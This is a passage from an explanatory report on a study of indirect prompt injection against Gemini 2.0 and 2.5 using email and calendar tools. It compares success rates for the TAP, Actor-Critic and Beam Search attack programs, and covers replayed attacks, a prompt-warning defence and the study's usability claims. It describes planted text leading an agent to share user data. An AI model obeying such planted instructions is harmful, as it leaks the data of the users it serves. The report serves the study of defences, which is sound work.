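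| Tool | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (used in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but much of that drop came from Beam Search. The average for the two programs that write fluent text fell only from 91% to 62%. How well the protection carried over to the calendar depended on the program. Actor-Critic's success rate fell by 38% of its original value with either tool, while TAP's fell by 46% with email and only 5% with the calendar.

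These figures do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, and they think this partly explains TAP's continued success.

### Replaying old attacks

Before running the adaptive attacks, Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts that contained attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 and involved five tools absent from the adversarial training. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%, but Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped there. The 18% is an average over many planted texts, while the adaptive tests report the best text from each program, so part of the gap between the two sets of results comes from how success was counted. Even so, TAP needed only 2,160 queries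 to find a text that worked in 94.6% of the calendar conversations.

Adaptive attacks can also miss the worst case. In earlier tests of eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, they did worse than replayed attacks in eight of 24 comparisons. Shi and colleagues suspect the cause is an effect like gradient masking, so they recommend testing with both kinds of attack.

Adding a warning to the prompt did more against TAP than adversarial training did. In the calendar test with the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But the warning could stop the model from sharing data when the user wants it to, and it may not work against attacks with several steps.

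Shi and colleagues argue that adversarial training did not make Gemini 2.5 less useful, citing its score of 1392 on a public chatbot leaderboard, which matched other leading models. The leaderboard does not measure how often the model wrongly treats harmless retrieved text as an attack. They also left out their results for other attacks, such as unauthorised payments, but say the general trends were similar.

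Newer models may resist planted instructions better. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of these attacks. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser filters.
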